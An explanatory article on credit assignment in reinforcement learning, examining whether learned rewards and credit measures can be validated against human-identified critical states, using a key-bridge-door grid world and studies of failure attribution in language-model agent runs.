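# Human-identified critical states as ground truth for evaluating learned credit

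## Background: trajectories, learned rewards and the moments that mattered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by acting and receiving a numerical reward for what follows. Many tasks give a reward only once, at the end, after dozens or thousands of decisions. The credit assignment problem is working out which of those decisions led to the reward, and methods for solving it typically give each step a number. Outside very small tasks, nobody knows the correct numbers. Researchers therefore sometimes show people the run that the method scored, ask them to mark the moments that decided the outcome, and check whether the method's high numbers fall on those moments. A good match is harder to interpret than it looks, and explaining why requires some more terms.

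### A key, a bridge and a door

In a small example grid world, an agent starts in a room with a key on the floor. A bridge leads out of the room over deep water and collapses once the agent has crossed. On the far side is a locked door. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Falling into the water ends the run with no reward, and so does reaching the door without the key, because the agent can't go back for it. Every other step gives 0.

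At each moment the agent is in some state (where it stands, whether it holds the key) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run; where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, observations take the place of states. The return is the total reward of the trajectory, here 1 or 0. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time $t$ onwards as

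$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R(S_k, A_k),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain sum, which is all the running example needs. The value of a state is the return to expect from there if a stated policy carries on:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Z_t \mid S_t = s\right].$$

The policy has to be stated because it determines how much each event changes the value. Suppose a half-trained agent picks up the key in half of its runs, crosses the bridge safely four times in five, and never fails at the door if it has the key. The value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has the key, and 1 once it reaches the far bank with the key. The whole reward arrives at the door, but the value rises at the key and on the bridge and does not change at the door. For an otherwise identical agent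 that always takes the key, the value at the start is already 0.8, so picking up the key adds nothing.

Tasks of this kind are a standard testbed. *Key-to-Door*, a family of grid worlds, places apples that carry their own reward between the key and the door. In a version where the apple rewards vary widely, *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an ordinary learning algorithm needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The noise from the apple rewards obscured the small, late signal from the key.

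### One outcome, many steps

Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961, observing that a single success depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later restatements and find that researchers agree on the informal idea but differ on how to measure it. They also give an example that distinguishes a good action from one that affected the outcome. In their task, the first action alone determines the outcome. Every later action is optimal, but any alternative would have led to the same reward. Similarly, once an agent has crossed the bridge with the key, if any route to the door will do, its choice of route is optimal but does not affect the outcome.

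Language-model agents have made the problem more pressing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and puts the typical agent run at ten to more than a hundred turns, each with a model call and a response from the environment. Runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end. If such a run fails, training methods that spread the reward evenly penalize the dozens of sound actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 as much as the call itself.

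Like a final reward, a human preference is a single signal that covers many steps. When someone watches two runs and says the left one was better, that one judgement covers all the steps in both runs together.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many tasks come without a reward function, so researchers use human preferences to learn one. A person can easily recognise a decent backflip, for example, but would find it very hard to write down a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows. The system cuts video segments of one to two seconds from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie, or declines to compare. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each step a reward $\hat r$ that accounts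 for these choices, and the agent trains on $\hat r$ as if it were the true reward. The contractors who made the comparisons took three to five seconds on average for each one, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time.

The link between step rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

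$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give each segment a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of 1 gives the first segment a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Training fits $\hat r$ to the recorded choices by minimising the cross-entropy between them and the predicted probabilities. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious.

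The formula sums the steps with equal weight. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model learn a weight for each step. Such weights are among the numbers that researchers later compare with human marks.

### Right about the preference, wrong about the moment

Because the formula contains only sums, many different assignments of reward to the steps in a segment produce the same total, fit the same preference label and incur the same training loss. The agent, however, trains on the individual steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and addresses it by updating the policy on whole segments instead of using the model's rewards for single steps.

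The key and the bridge show how far apart two equally good answers can lie.

| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0 | +1 |
| Opening the door | +1 | 0 |
| Run ends any other way, key in hand | 0 | −1 |
| Every other step | 0 | 0 |

Either column sums to 1 over any complete run that succeeds and to 0 over any that fails. No number of comparisons between complete runs can therefore distinguish A from B, even though A assigns all the reward to the door and B assigns it all to the key.

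Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. (In the table, $\Phi$ is 1 while the agent holds the key.) If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of a run and the same at every starting point, even infinitely many noisy comparisons of complete runs cannot detect the shaping. Short clips do help. If people compare a clip of the agent picking up the key with one of it pacing the room, reward A predicts that they will prefer the key clip 50% of the time, and reward B predicts 73%. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments, down to single steps, the ambiguity disappears for every transition that can occur. But the proof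 needs infinite data and people whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which is unlikely for contractors who spend about four seconds on each comparison.

Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so an agent trained to perfection on B does just as well as one trained on A. The ambiguity can therefore be harmless for training, but it leaves no way to tell from the learned reward which moment mattered.

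The problem is worse with finite data. *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) argues that when labels are scarce, the choice among reward functions that fit the data becomes arbitrary, so a model can get a trajectory's total reward right but distribute it wrongly among the steps. Such a model does poorly on behaviour unlike its training data.

Two sets of experiments show what a wrong attribution can look like behind a good test score. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. On held-out comparisons the models were right 93% to 98% of the time. Agents trained on them then did this:

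| Task | Preference accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly every training run of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the lips. Tien and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward, so human error cannot explain this.

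In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately confounded size with colour. Their robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 98% of preferences correctly, but its accuracy fell to 54% when they swapped the colours. A version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the wrong cube. In a version trained on two tasks, adding the reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") to the training data raised accuracy on swapped colours from 60% to 82%. These failures concern features more than moments, but a step's reward is a function of its features, so a model that has learned to reward "red" will give high reward at whichever step the red cube leaves the table.

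### Why ask people, and what the check assumes

If preference accuracy cannot validate the step rewards, they need another check. In a toy task, one can compute which steps matter. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a one-dimensional corridor with a key and a door. It defines critical states as those where changing the policy would gain the most, and finds a peak when the agent picks up the key. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a five-by-five grid with 400 states and a thirteen-step solution. There, picking up the key receives about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later, although the pickup itself gives no reward.

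Larger tasks call for replay, which means restoring the run to a given step, trying other actions, and counting how often each one leads to success. Haiyue Zhang (2026) did this in *Credit Without Ground Truth* for a language-model agent doing household chores in a simulator, which made it possible to return to earlier steps. Measuring 172 turns took 27,520 continuations, split into two independent batches as a check. The batches agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (a Pearson correlation of 0.74) but much less on how the turns ranked (a rank correlation of 0.33 across all turns). Within single runs the rankings agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60 where it could be computed. The effect was clearly different from zero in only 3 of the 172 turns.

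Asking people looks easier than running continuations, since anyone who watches the agent leave the room without the key can see what went wrong. Pignatelli and colleagues list such knowledge of cause and effect among the accepted ways to test a credit method. They cite researchers who checked whether credit in a skiing game was assigned to passing between the poles, the only thing that earns reward there. In those cases the researchers knew the rules of the game. Using annotators' marks as ground truth for an arbitrary run extends this idea and requires three assumptions.

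One assumption behind using human-identified critical states as ground truth is that annotators agree on them. If one annotator marks the moment the agent missed the key and another marks its slip on the bridge, no method can match both, and a low score may reflect the annotators' disagreement more than the method's quality.

Another assumption is that people mark the same quantity that the model estimates. There is good reason to doubt this even for simple preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to hit the wall; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the summed-reward formula gives a higher score to the car that is about to crash. The paper proposes that people instead judge by regret, meaning how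 far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. It found that regret predicted real people's choices in a grid world better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people do judge by regret, a standard reward model learns something close to the optimal advantage, the amount by which an action falls short of the best one, and engineers have been calling it reward. According to *SP3O* (2026), most preference-based work still assumes summed reward.

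Credit has the same problem, because it depends on the agent used for comparison. In the thirteen-step grid, the steps after the door get almost no credit against a baseline that already navigates well, but they get some against a random baseline, with less for steps nearer the goal. Chenchen Zhang's survey makes the general point that "credit" refers to a different quantity if the alternative action or the policy that continues afterwards changes. An annotator told only to mark the step that mattered most has to choose a comparison herself, and may not notice that she is doing so.

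The remaining assumption is that people identify the critical moments correctly. If the agent leaves the key on the floor, steps on to the bridge and falls into the water, a viewer might well mark the fall, because it is dramatic and ends the run. But the run was lost as soon as the agent could no longer go back for the key, since a safe crossing would have ended at a locked door. The rules here are simple enough for a careful viewer to get this right, but they may not be in a long log from a language-model agent. Chenchen Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical logs, in which the same action raises the expected reward by a half in one world and lowers it by a half in the other, because of something the log does not record. No method that uses only the log can tell the two worlds apart. A person reading the same log can't do better either, except by using what she already knows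 about things like keys and doors.

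## Formal definitions of credit and of critical states

A formal definition of credit specifies the comparison that an annotator would otherwise have to choose. Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit in general as a function of an action, a goal and a context (usually the state, sometimes also the policy or the rest of the run), and they tabulate nine versions from deep reinforcement learning. They conclude that nobody has formally defined the term, which leaves researchers without a "single source of truth" for judging any one measure.

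For a comparison with human marks, most of these definitions reduce to three ideas. Value change is how much a step changed the expected return, which in a success-or-failure task is the chance of success. State importance is how much the choice of action in a state mattered, whichever action the agent took. Counterfactual dependence is whether the run would have ended differently without the step. In ordinary speech, "decisive" or "critical" could mean any of the three.

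The key, the bridge and the door are enough to pull them apart. The agent is again the half-trained one, which takes the key with probability 0.5, crosses safely with probability 0.8 and never fails at the door with the key in hand. To keep the sums short, treat each event as one decision with two options, one of which loses the run. (In a real grid world the agent takes many small steps, and turning away from the door for a moment would cost it next to nothing.)

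### Value change

On a successful run the agent's value goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1 and stays there, so the value changes are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.6, which is the return of 1 minus the value at the start. The same holds for any run, because each value along the way enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (V_{t+1} - V_t) = V_T - V_0,$$

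where $V_T$ stands for the return. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It gives value change something one would want from credit, a fixed total to share out among the steps. An agent that takes the key and then falls off the bridge has changes of +0.4 and −0.8, which add up to −0.4. An agent that leaves the key behind loses 0.4 on the spot, and nothing it does afterwards changes the value, which is already 0.

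If intermediate steps carry rewards, each change in value has to include the reward just received. Consider the two reward functions that no comparison of complete runs could distinguish. One gives 1 for opening the door, and the other gives 1 for picking up the key and subtracts 1 if the run then fails. Under the second, picking up the key gives a reward of 1 and leaves an expected future return of −0.2. The value at the start was 0.4, so the change is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, the same as under the first. The two functions give their rewards at different steps, but their value changes are identical. This is a good reason to compare human marks with the value changes that a learned reward implies rather than with the step rewards themselves.

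Value change is closely related to the advantage, a quantity that many training methods estimate. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the value change of a step equals the advantage of the action. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, work out what happens when chance plays a part. Their opening example is a lottery. Two people pick their numbers, one of them wins a million dollars, and the winner's choice was no better than the loser's. Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary player, nature,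 and give nature an advantage function too. Without discounting, the return then splits into

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \big[A(s_t,a_t) + B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big], \qquad B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

The $A$ terms are the agent's skill and the $B$ terms its luck.

So far, a fall from the bridge has been the agent's own misstep. Suppose instead that the planks give way one time in five, however carefully the agent walks. The values stay the same, so the value change is still +0.2 for a safe crossing and −0.8 for a fall. But the advantage of stepping on to the bridge is now 0, and the whole change is due to luck. An annotator who marks the crossing as decisive could mean that the agent's actions decided the outcome or that luck did. The difference matters for improving the agent, because if luck decided the outcome, there is nothing to improve at the bridge.

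Advantages also average to zero over the actions that the policy takes. At the bridge, a careless agent's advantage is 0.2 in four runs out of five and −0.8 in the fifth. An agent that reliably acts correctly therefore gets almost no credit for doing so, however badly the run would have ended after a mistake.

### Reward redistribution

Outside small tasks, the values needed to compute value changes have to come from a learned model. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses such a model in a method called reward redistribution. A network is trained on completed runs to predict the final return from each point in a run. The difference between two consecutive predictions becomes the reward for the step between them. In the key-and-bridge world, a network with perfect predictions would output 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1 over a successful run. The key would receive 0.4, the bridge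 0.2 and the door nothing, with the initial 0.4 credited at the start. An extra reward at the end makes up for any prediction error, so that the total matches the original return.

The reason for choosing differences is a theorem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. They prove that for tasks with a single reward at the end this happens exactly when the expected new reward is the difference between consecutive action values:

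$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The agent can then learn how good an action is by averaging the immediate reward, without waiting for the end of the run. They compare this to a business that repairs and sells pocket watches. If the owner knows the average delivery cost, she can add it to the repair cost at the start, then average over past repairs to judge whether a brand is worth accepting.

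Using action values shifts some of the credit to a later step. In the version where the planks determine whether the crossing succeeds, stepping on to the bridge has an action value of 0.8, and the next action, on the far bank, has an action value of 1. The 0.2 for a lucky crossing is therefore assigned to the action after the crossing. If an annotator marks the crossing and the scoring rule accepts only exact matches, even a perfectly computed redistribution is scored as wrong at that step.

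Imperfect predictions cause a more serious problem. When the true value doesn't change, any fluctuation in the prediction assigns credit to a step that did nothing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM, a network with a memory, partly for this reason. Its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new, while a network without memory has to estimate the return afresh at every step. They still list spurious rewards among the limitations. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm gave faster learning on 32 and higher final scores on 29. These results are weak evidence that the credit was right, because the same paper proves that any redistribution, good or bad, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An illustration from the game Bowling is more relevant. The score comes only at the end, and the redistributed reward falls on the actions that steer the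 ball into the pins, but the illustration covers only one episode and was judged by eye.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) measured how often learned credit picks out known key events. It replaces the LSTM network with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to find what related proteins have in common. Alignment finds the events that a few successful demonstrations share, and a step earns reward if it brings the run closer to that shared pattern. The test used a one-dimensional world with a key and a chest, where the designers know which steps matter. A key event counted as detected if its redistributed reward exceeded the average for that run. With two, five or ten training episodes and 1,000 test episodes, alignment detected 96% of the key events on average and the LSTM 46%. Using so little training data favours alignment, as Patil and colleagues intended.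 The alignment score also measures a slightly different quantity, because it is highest for rare events that recur across the successful demonstrations. This is closer to whether success requires the event than to how much the event raised the chance of success.

### State importance

Value change depends on which action the agent took. State importance does not, and a state can be important even if the agent handles it without trouble every time. Its main use so far has been in explaining agents to people. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help users decide whether to trust a robot by showing them only the few situations in which its choice of action really matters. They gave two definitions of a critical state. One compares the value of the best action with $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$, the plain average of the values of all the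 available actions:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s) > t.$$

A state passes if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well, with the threshold $t$ settling what "much" means. The other uses the entropy of the policy, which is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions:

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) < t.$$

Entropy identifies critical states only if training rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still performing well. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues trained their agent to act randomly where it could and still found action values more reliable, because a policy may appear more random without any change in its behaviour.

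HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, picks clips for a video summary of an agent. It uses the gap between the best and the worst action, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

As the agent runs, HIGHLIGHTS keeps the states with the largest gaps, along with a few steps before and after each. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares two agents by the situations where they disagree, implements a later variant that uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2019) proposed using the variance of the action values instead.

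With only two actions, all the formulas based on action values rank states in the same order, but with more actions their rankings can differ. A later paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022), describes a car on a straight road with no traffic. The driver's choice of action matters little, except that a sudden turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall. As an illustration, suppose the driver has ten possible actions, nine of which lead to a return of 1 and one to a return of 0. On a narrow ledge, by contrast, one action is safe and the other nine are ruinous.

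| Measure | Empty road | Narrow ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance across actions | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Most people would call the ledge critical but not the road. Consistent with that judgment, the gap between the best action's value and the average is larger at the ledge, as is the gap between the best and second-best values. The gap between the best and worst values is the same in both states, and so is the variance, which is largest when half the actions are good and half are bad.

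Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it before computing the variance, and think this may be closer to what people regard as critical. The weighting handles the empty-road case, since a competent driver almost never swerves. But it also makes the ledge uncritical for an agent that never missteps, and I doubt many people watching would agree.

### Counterfactual dependence

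A step is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it, all else held fixed. On the successful run this is easy to settle. Remove the key, the crossing or the opening of the door and the run fails, so all three are pivotal, and equally so. The test gives a yes or a no, and has no way of making one step count for more than another. Failed runs are more interesting:

| Run | Value changes | Pivotal steps |
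|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, crosses, opens the door | +0.4, +0.2, 0 | All three |
| Takes the key, falls | +0.4, −0.8 | The fall |
| Leaves the key, crosses, finds the door locked | −0.4, 0, 0 | Leaving the key |
| Leaves the key, falls | −0.4, 0 | None |

In the last run, an agent with the key would still have fallen, and an agent that had not fallen would still have met a locked door. Each mistake was enough to lose the run, so neither was pivotal, though people would still say the agent did something wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on how people assign responsibility in cases like this. Value change assigns the whole loss to the first mistake because it is measured in order through the run.

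The condition "all else held fixed" also requires information that a recording doesn't contain. The second run ended in the water, so the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done at the door. The table assumes the agent would have opened the door, which is safe only because this agent always does. In a longer task, the usual solution is to change one action and let the policy continue, which gives a probability of success. If the agent in the third run had taken the key, it would have succeeded 80% of the time.

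Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, build explanations on this principle. One of their algorithms starts from a state in a recorded run, makes the agent deviate for a few steps, and then lets it follow its policy. It shows the user both versions, with the average reward that a learned reward function gives each. They favour starting states where the policy has low entropy, and so use state importance to choose which counterfactuals to show.

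If the policy continues after the action, all three ideas compare action values in a single state. The advantage compares the action taken with the policy's average, state importance compares the best action with the worst or the average, and the counterfactual question compares the action taken with one particular alternative.

### The same run under each definition

For the successful run, the numbers come out as follows. Low entropy means high importance; the other rows read the usual way round.

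| Measure | Key | Bridge | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best minus worst | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance, equal weights | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance, weighted by the policy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Policy entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Pivotal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Value change ranks the key first and the door last, and entropy reverses that order. The best-minus-worst gap ties the bridge and the door for first, and counterfactual dependence ties all three. An annotator who marks the door is therefore right under some of these definitions and as wrong as possible under others. Because "critical" has no single formal meaning, a study that reports agreement between learned credit and human marks needs to state which quantity the model was estimating and which one the annotators had in mind.

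### Dependence on the policy and the reward

Most of these numbers depend on the agent as well as the task. If the agent takes the key with probability $p$ and crosses safely with probability $q$, the value changes on a successful run are $q(1-p)$, $1-q$ and 0, and the best-minus-worst gaps are $q$, 1 and 1. Training the agent to always take the key reduces the value change there to 0 but leaves the gap at 0.8. If instead $q$ falls to 0.4, the value changes become 0.2 at the key and 0.6 at the bridge, so the bridge now has the larger change. An agent that never fails has a value of 1 throughout, so value change assigns no credit to any state, even though every gap is 1.

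One claim behind reward redistribution, as Patil and colleagues describe it, is that the action values of an optimal policy form a staircase that rises whenever the agent completes a sub-task. In a deterministic task without discounting, a policy that never errs has no such staircase, because the steps appear only while some risk of failure remains, as it does for an agent that is still learning or exploring.

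The importance of a state also depends on the player's skill. In an example from Spielberg and Azaria, a basketball player has a chance to take a three-point shot. The moment seems more critical for a professional, who may well score, than for a novice, who will probably miss regardless. In their 2019 paper, they avoided this dependence by using the action values of the optimal policy. They dropped that requirement in their 2022 paper, arguing that people often don't know the optimal policy and so couldn't use it to judge criticality. The change is sensible for annotators, but it leaves open whose skill they should assume.

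The scale of the reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which actions are best, but it multiplies value changes and gaps by ten and the variance by a hundred. Any fixed threshold then selects different states. With best minus average as the measure and a threshold of 0.45, the bridge and the door are critical and the key is not, but doubling the rewards makes all three critical.

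In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) design short sets of questions to check whether a robot's behaviour fits a human's reward function. They compute the tester's critical states and ask the robot what it would do in each, so the test compares actions, which have no scale. They decided against asking the robot for its own critical states and comparing the two lists. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, and the gaps between action values can be arbitrarily large, so two parties who agree completely about what to do may still list different critical states. Someone would have to tune a threshold for each party, which they consider impractical. Even the test they chose needed careful tuning of the tester's threshold and asked many redundant questions in their grid worlds.

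The objection also applies to human marks, where the annotator is the tester. Comparing ranks within a run avoids the problem of scale, but not the rest of the objection. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 10 for falling into the water. The best choice at each of the three points stays the same, but the value change at the bridge rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The value change at the key is still 0.4, so the bridge now ranks first. An annotator who knows only that the agent should reach the door cannot account for this.

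### State importance and human judgement

Spielberg and Azaria describe criticality as a person's estimate of how widely the consequences of the available actions differ, and accept that different people may produce different, equally legitimate functions. In the video game Pong, for example, one function marks every state in which the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle, and another gives more weight the nearer the ball gets. Taken literally, this description makes every human mark correct, so no experiment could show that an annotator had got a state wrong. Spielberg and Azaria don't need such an experiment, because they use the estimates to speed up learning. In a toy road network, where the choices are easy to see, they gave their algorithm a function that marked only junctions and end points as critical. It found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with 6,000 for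 a standard method.

Huang and colleagues likewise treat the states that a user considers critical as the ground truth, but note that this set is unknown and may vary between users. In their first study, 72 people judged six positions in Pong and agreed that only two were truly critical, both with the ball close to the agent's paddle. This matches the formal idea of a critical state, since a paddle with plenty of time can move almost anywhere. But the researchers chose Pong because its critical states are clear, so this agreement is close to a best case.

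Their second study, with 60 participants, used states computed from two agents in a motorway simulator, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The agents crashed at similar rates (once per 700 time steps and once per 640), but the less trained agent failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants agreed significantly more with the ten critical states selected for the better-trained agent than with the ten selected for the other. The researchers themselves considered two of the less trained agent's states false alarms. So when computed importance and human judgement disagree, the fault may lie in the learned action values rather than in the definition or the people.

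Even when the action values are accurate, the states they mark as critical can look wrong. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed the gap between the best and worst action values in a small version of Pac-Man and found the largest gaps where Pac-Man was right beside the food. Those gaps are real, since eating the food and walking away from it lead to quite different returns, but the paper points out that nobody would expect to have to give Pac-Man guidance there.

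*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) gives two driving examples that distinguish importance from danger. In the first, a car follows another at a safe distance with more cars to its left and right. Changing lanes or accelerating would cause a crash, so keeping a constant speed is far better than any alternative. The action gap is therefore large, even though the situation is ordinary. In the second, a collision is about to happen and no action can prevent it. All the actions have similar values, so the gap is close to zero despite the danger.

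Du and Driggs-Campbell tested whether the difference matters in practice by searching for failures of a self-driving controller on a simulated three-lane motorway with 40 vehicles. A search algorithm controlled the eight cars nearest the controller's own and tried to cause a collision, guided by one of three rewards. The first was a heuristic based on the distance to the car ahead. The second was the difference between the controller's best and average action values. The third came from a classifier trained on people's labels of states as dangerous or not, and used the heuristic where the classifier was unsure. They then measured what share of each failed drive broke a published set of mathematical rules for safe driving.

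The action gap did only slightly better than the heuristic. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of unsafe steps rose from 21% with the heuristic to 32% with the human labels, and the distribution shifted in the same direction in the other. Because the driving rules are independent of the labels, the search did more than reproduce its labellers' preferences. The comparison with the action gap was less fair, because the human-label reward could use the heuristic and the gap reward could not.

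The labels and the action gap also measure different things. The labellers judged whether a state was dangerous, which depends on how low its value is, while the gap measures how much the value still depends on the next action. For example, an agent crossing the bridge without the key has a value of 0 and an action gap of 0, but a viewer who knows about the locked door would call its state dangerous.

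## How people mark the decisive step, and how far they agree

The instructions largely determine whether an annotator marks a danger, a mistake or a turning point. Many recent labels come from failed runs of language-model agents, because developers want to know which step to fix. In this task, called failure attribution, annotators read the log of a failed run and mark the step or steps they hold responsible. Researchers then run an automatic method on the same logs and usually score it by the share of runs in which it picks the marked step. If a second annotator would often have marked a different step, a low score is hard to interpret.

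### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree by luck, especially when they have few answers to choose from. Suppose they read 100 runs and say whether each one contains a mistake. Both say yes to 70 runs, both say no to 10, and they disagree on the other 20, ten each way. That is 80% agreement. But each of them says yes to 80% of the runs, so two people answering at random at those rates would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

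$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for runs that some annotators did not label.

Suppose the same two people mark the decisive step in 100 failed runs of 50 steps each, and again agree on 80. If their marks fall evenly along the runs, they will match by chance one time in 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 0.80, compared with 0.38 for the yes-or-no question. In long runs, kappa for the exact step nearly equals the raw agreement, and it does not adjust for the extra difficulty of a long log.

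That difficulty is considerable, partly because a long run contains more mistakes to choose from. In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for every wrong step in 50 failed runs. They found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more of them. Only one step in each run was labelled as the critical error.

The way a log divides a run into steps can also affect measured agreement. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 223-step run in which a team of agents planned a trip on a budget of $1,200. One agent misread nightly room prices as two-night totals for five properties in a single output, which the log records as steps 73 to 77. The official label is step 73, the first misreading, but the property in the final itinerary is from step 74. An annotator who marked step 74 would have understood the failure, yet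 under exact matching her answer would be as wrong as step 200.

### What annotators have to look for

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They formally define a mistake as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place and the later steps "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, they label the earliest as decisive.

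Which step counts as decisive depends on what that adjustment covers. If it also fixes every later mistake, the first mistake in any run is decisive, even if the agent repaired it soon after, because the corrected run has no mistakes from then on. If it leaves unrelated later mistakes in place, a run with two separate fatal mistakes, such as the one in which the agent left the key behind and then fell off the bridge, has no decisive step.

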